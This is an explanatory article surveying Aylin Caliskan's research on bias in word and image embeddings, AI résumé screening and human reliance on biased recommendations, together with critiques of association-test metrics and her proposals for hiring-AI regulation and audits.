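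The seven models included the Google News embedding from the team's check, but not the large GloVe embedding behind the main 2017 results. After whitening, three of the Google News effects lost significance: one of the racial tests and the links of math and science with men. The career and family result fell only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.81. The whitened numbers aren't obviously better here, because the Google News embedding was the least distorted of the seven and whitening slightly worsened its match with human judgments on two of three benchmarks. Ono and colleagues say their work does not invalidate earlier findings, and offer whitening as a way to check them.

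### Do the scores predict behavior?

For anyone auditing an AI system, the more important doubt is whether a biased embedding leads to biased behavior in the systems that use it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with unequal error rates in several tasks and languages. The correlation was positive only in very restricted settings, and in many cases it was absent or negative. The paper still recommended the WEAT for studying bias in human texts, which was much of the test's original purpose, but advised against relying on it to measure bias in models.

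Caliskan has replied with several studies. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, by Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), is the most direct. It covers three models that place images and text in a shared embedding space. In one experiment, the team scored 1,000 face images from a social group by whether each image's embedding was closer to positive or negative words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 texts that best matched each image, and calculated how positive those texts were. Across 114 such analyses, covering six groups defined by race and gender, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.83.

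Ghate and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak links because they fine-tuned their models, or trained them further for a particular task, which can introduce biases that the original embedding lacked. Ghate and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs. The explanation is plausible, but it limits their reply to the earlier studies, since companies often fine-tune models. Retrieval is also an easy case for an embedding test, because the model chooses text by its closeness to the image in the same space that the test measures. The researchers acknowledge that this might make a link seem intuitive, but point out that its strength varied considerably between groups.

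A much larger study by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, also appeared in 2025, at the language-processing conference NAACL. They ran 26 association tests on 131 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that connects images with text. The associations went in the expected direction in 78.86% of the 3,406 cases. The choice of training data predicted bias best, while a model's size and design had no significant effect. Data sets that developers had filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce more bias.

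The "downstream performance" in that title means accuracy on 35 standard tasks, so the study doesn't show whether biased embeddings lead to biased decisions. More accurate models had stronger associations of flowers and instruments with pleasantness, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. The pattern was weaker and less consistent for social groups. Most correlations for race and age were insignificant, and two for gender were negative. The study also bears on the dispute over word lists, because replacing the older pleasant and unpleasant items with ones that people had rated made results vary 34% less in the text-only tests, but only 4.8% less overall.

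In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) replaced cosine similarity with the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) for models that generate text. They give a model a neutral prompt such as "These words are associated: man and" and record how strongly it predicts each attribute word as the continuation. They then convert these predictions into shares that add up to 1, so "math" gets a high score only if it is more likely than "poetry", "art" and the other words on the list. Putting these shares into the WEAT formula in place of the cosines gives an effect size. This avoids the geometric problem, though the result still depends on the choice of words.

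Hodel and colleagues tried RPAM on GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and it reproduced all ten of the 2017 associations in all three. To test RPAM against the models' behavior, they asked the chatbot version of Mistral to rate the pleasantness of 398 words from one to five, and the ratings correlated at 0.73 with RPAM's scores. They also had the other two models label film reviews as positive or negative. RPAM scored 0.74 for Mistral and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 trained for that task on F1, a measure of agreement where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect agreement 1.

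These results are strong for a measure that doesn't use the finished text, but they don't yet answer the critics. The behavioral tests used mostly non-social words and film reviews, so they show that RPAM can predict what a model will present as pleasant, but not whether it can predict how a model treats people. People's ratings of the same words and reviews predicted both Mistral models' output better than RPAM did, at 0.89 and 0.93. RPAM also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies often withhold.

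Researchers can test closed models with a version of the IAT that uses only prompts. It asks a model to assign each word on a list to one of two groups, and scores the answers from −1 to 1 according to how closely they follow the stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that show little bias when asked directly still show it on this test, and that letting a model reason before answering reduces some of these biases. The test comes closer to measuring behavior because it examines a model's answers, but sorting words is not the same as making a decision about someone. In August 2026, a month after RPAM, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) repeated the warning that a model's bias score can change while its behavior stays the same.

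## George Washington and Washington: bias in images and hiring, and AI policy

### From words to images

At George Washington University, Caliskan and her student Ryan Steed extended the WEAT from words to images. Most earlier research on bias in computer vision had studied models that learn from labeled pictures, so the bias could have come from the labels. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020), they tested two models that had learned from pictures alone. iGPT, whose design is based on GPT-2, learns to predict the next pixel of an image. SimCLRv2 learns by comparing altered versions of its training images. Both were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

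Because a pixel, unlike most words, has no meaning by itself, Steed and Caliskan computed one embedding for each whole picture. They then applied the WEAT's formulas unchanged, replacing the words with pictures, such as those of flowers and insects. They called this the Image Embedding Association Test.

Steed and Caliskan tested the models for 15 human biases and found eight, from a preference for flowers over insects to associations with race and gender. The other seven tests gave no significant result, but they all used small sets of pictures, which make an effect hard to detect. Steed and Caliskan suggested that the models had learned from how people are shown in web photographs, where men often wear suits and women often appear with flowers. They based this on known patterns in image collections and did not test it by changing the training pictures.

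In Seattle, Caliskan continued this research with Robert Wolfe and Sourojit Ghosh. She and Wolfe wrote a 2022 paper on how models that connect images with text associate being American with being White. She and Ghosh studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, and reported in 2023 that it tends to depict a "person" as a light-skinned Western man and to sexualize women of color. In 2024 they also studied how users of different genders and nationalities felt about its pictures of people like them, which an association test can't measure.

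The psychologists Mahzarin Banaji and Tessa Charlesworth have worked with Caliskan on text and images. Banaji helped devise the standard scoring method for the IAT. In 2022 the three published a study of how English-language books represented social groups over 200 years. Banaji also joined Wolfe and Caliskan in a study of hypodescent, the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. Charlesworth later co-wrote the study that linked biased image embeddings to the texts a model retrieves.

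### Screening résumés

Caliskan studied hiring mainly with Kyra Wilson, a doctoral student at the Information School. In a University of Washington news release (2025), Caliskan said that privacy concerns make real hiring data "almost impossible" to get, so she and Wilson simulated the process.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, treated résumé screening as a kind of search. A model turns a job description and résumés into embeddings and ranks the résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description. A recruiter then reads only the top-ranked résumés. They tested three models designed for such searches, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, all built on Mistral-7B. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations from chief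 executive to schoolteacher. Before adding names, they checked that the models ranked résumés from the right occupation above the others.

To signal race and gender, they put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, which included Latisha and Kenya for Black women and Demetrius and Abdul for Black men. For each job description, they took the top 10% of résumés and tested whether one group appeared significantly more often than another. With three models and nine occupations, they ran 27 tests for each comparison.

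| Names compared | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male / female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male / White female | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White female / Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black female / Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White male / Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |
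| White / Black, equally common names | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. The models favored White men's names over Black men's in every test, but that doesn't mean they rejected every Black man. Readers could easily miss this distinction in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model*, Wilson and Caliskan's (2025) summary for Brookings, which says that Black men's names "were selected" 0% of the time. The 8.6% in the first row can't come from 27 tests alone, since 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number. It would fit 7 out of 81, so Wilson and Caliskan may have combined results from several cutoffs.

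The gender results are hard to reconcile, because male names did better overall but female names were preferred more often within each race. Wilson and Caliskan take such patterns as evidence that bias against people with two identities isn't simply the sum of two separate biases, and that testing only for race or only for gender could miss the heavy disadvantage for Black men.

The most important qualification, in the last row of the table, is that the result depends on how common the names are. For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, because White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about that much. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, and the models favored Black names more than twice as often as White ones. The models may therefore have been favoring familiar names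 as much as White ones. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, though it may matter little to applicants, since the first set of names is closer to what an employer would receive. An auditor could also get opposite results from the same model by changing the list of names. Caliskan already knew that rare names cause problems, having published a paper on them with Wolfe in 2021.

When the résumés were shortened to only a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, probably because the name made up more of the text.

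Unlike the embedding's associations in the 2017 study, the résumé models' preferences did not closely follow the share of women in each occupation. For example, they favored female names for some engineering jobs, though women hold only 15.4% of those jobs. Wilson and Caliskan concluded that the models treat White and male as the default regardless of the job. The reversal with equally common names weakens that explanation, at least for race.

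The models were general ones that had not been trained further on data from a particular field, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025). A company's own product might behave differently. Newer chatbots also behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest, favored White and male candidates. It favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.80 points. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, likewise found that models sometimes favor historically marginalized groups. These studies tested models that generate answers, so they don't directly contradict the results for embeddings, but they show that nobody should assume which groups a hiring model favors without testing it.

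### How people respond to biased recommendations

In a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers correct a biased model. The team included Mattea Sim of Indiana University and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the University of Washington.

The researchers analyzed choices by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant completed up to four scenarios, with four minutes in each to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. The other four were about equally qualified, and anyone who chose three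 of them had to take two from one racial group and one from the other. Someone with no preference would choose a White majority half the time.

ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could match them in quality. All the candidates were men. Their names and their memberships in groups such as a Hispanic Student Union signaled their race. Half of the 16 jobs were high-paying, such as construction manager, and half were low-paying, such as housekeeper.

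Participants saw no AI recommendations in the first scenario. The other three scenarios came in random order. One had neutral recommendations, one had moderately biased recommendations that either copied or reversed the preferences of the three models from the 2024 study, and one had severely biased recommendations that endorsed both candidates from one side and neither from the other. After removing failed attention checks and scenarios with a programming error, the team had 1,526 decisions. The table gives their estimate of how often participants chose a White majority.

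| AI recommendation | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favors White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favors White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favors the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favors the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants followed the AI's bias in either direction. With moderate bias, their choices didn't differ significantly from the recommendations. They followed the recommendations slightly less closely only when the bias was severe. A low opinion of the AI did little to reduce its influence. Participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority for well-paid jobs when the AI severely favored the other group.

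Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched a common stereotype, but by 49.3% when it contradicted one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar prejudices more easily than unfamiliar ones, though this part of their analysis was exploratory.

Some participants took an IAT on race and social status before choosing candidates, and others took it after. Those who took it first appeared to make choices that were up to 13% less stereotyped. The abstract presents this as a possible remedy, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The IAT scores didn't predict participants' choices, so if the effect is real, it may come from reminding people about bias.

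The experiment gives good evidence that a human reviewer won't automatically cancel a model's bias, but it doesn't show that reviewers would pass over a better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. The candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation didn't mean choosing a worse one, and it was a reasonable way to break a tie for someone who assumed the recommendation had some basis. Participants also saw each kind of recommendation only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months might notice one, or might stop checking the recommendations.

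Simulated hiring can't settle this, because no one is hired or held accountable for a bad choice. It also can't show how often real employers use biased tools or how many applicants lose interviews because of them. Wilson and colleagues called for studies of experienced recruiters, and *Resume-ing Control* (2026) examines how recruiters perceive their own control when they use generative AI.

In 2026, Caliskan's group presented "Resume Screening, Fast and Slow" at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Soham Chatterjee joined the four researchers from the earlier study for this paper, which again examines how biased recommendations influence human decisions. Its title echoes *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book about quick intuition and slower deliberation. The 2025 paper cited Kahneman to explain its four-minute limit, because people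 in a hurry may rely on biased shortcuts.

### Motivated reasoning and AI safety

Caliskan has recently moved from studying the associations that models learn to studying how models reason with them. In "Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning" (2026), she, Saloni Dash, Amélie Reymond and Emma Spiro found motivated reasoning in models told to adopt a persona.

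Models may need a persona to show motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political reasoning with base models and found that the models did not behave as people had. Perhaps the two papers differ because a persona gives a model a side to defend, which it otherwise lacks. If so, a model could pass a test without a persona and still reason badly once a company or user gives it one.

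The Schmidt Sciences project studies when and why motivated reasoning occurs, which a WEAT score can't show. Other recent papers from Caliskan's group also deal with safety. One examines how guardrail models, which filter other models' output, affect bias against 93 stigmatized groups. Another covers personalized safety, the idea that a safe answer for one user may be unsafe for another.

### Policy positions

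In her 2023 interview with AIhub, Caliskan asked for regulation and said that before releasing a model, developers should have to provide technical guarantees that it will not do too much harm. She thinks some bias is unavoidable, so regulators would have to decide how much is acceptable. Caliskan said that researchers still had to work out which definition of fairness suits which use. She also wanted better data, changes to models and their outputs, and more public awareness. She said of her work on the problem since 2015 that "we haven't made much headway."

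Caliskan began writing for Brookings in 2021 with an article on detecting and mitigating bias in language processing. In her next article, *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems*, Caliskan and Steed (2022) applied their research on images to newer programs such as the image generator DALL-E 2. They argued that such programs produce new stereotypes, which then shape how people think. As the title suggests, they treated bias as a permanent risk to manage. In 2024 Caliskan and the statistician Kristian Lum argued that effective regulation requires an understanding of general-purpose AI, models that people can use for many tasks.

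Caliskan made more specific demands in the two 2025 articles, both written with Wilson. In April, they called for regular mandatory audits of hiring systems, with public results. They wanted employers to tell applicants about the use of AI, obtain their consent and let them appeal. Their model was the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which already lets American applicants dispute errors in background checks. They also wanted laws to recognize discrimination based on a combination of identities, as California did in 2024, so that a Black woman, for example, would not have to prove discrimination by race or sex alone.

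New York City has required audits since 2023, but its law exempts firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers and lets the firms themselves decide whether they qualify. Wilson and Caliskan wanted no such exemption. In their later experiment, human reviewers mostly reproduced the bias they saw, which supported this position. Wilson and Caliskan still want people involved in hiring because people, unlike software, can take responsibility for a decision.

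In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (November 2025), Wilson and Caliskan asked for laws that cover unintentional as well as intentional harm, incentives for responsible development, and more funding to develop ways of assessing AI's effects. A Texas law passed that year covers only intentional discrimination by companies, while Colorado's law, then due to take effect in 2026, also covers unintentional discrimination. Wilson and Caliskan thought harm should count whatever the intention, pointing out that an unintended bias can make Black patients wait longer for an organ transplant, while a deliberate correction can make a diagnosis more accurate.

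The article also argued that biased recommendations threaten people's autonomy, because they influence decisions without people realizing it. The experiment only partly supports this. Participants were clearly influenced, but the candidates were equally qualified, so participants may have had no firm preference for the AI to override.

Opponents of such laws say they stifle innovation and burden small businesses. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, gave both reasons in 2025 for vetoing a bill against AI discrimination. Wilson and Caliskan replied that regulation can steer innovation in a useful direction, and that tax incentives could offset the cost of responsible development. Their reply works better for companies that build AI than for small firms that only buy it, which were part of Youngkin's concern. Exempting small firms would also have a drawback. Caliskan had warned in a 2024 University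 of Washington release that small companies might turn to these models to save time and take on great risk.

Mandatory audits also need a reliable method, and the reversal over names shows how easily a poor one could mislead. Wilson and Caliskan asked for standardized test materials and for independent auditors to have access to companies' systems. A later study strengthened the case for independence. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found racial disparities in a Pymetrics hiring tool, in real use, that scores applicants on online games instead of résumés. According to Fortune (2026), Pymetrics's own earlier analysis had found no disparities large enough to raise legal concerns.
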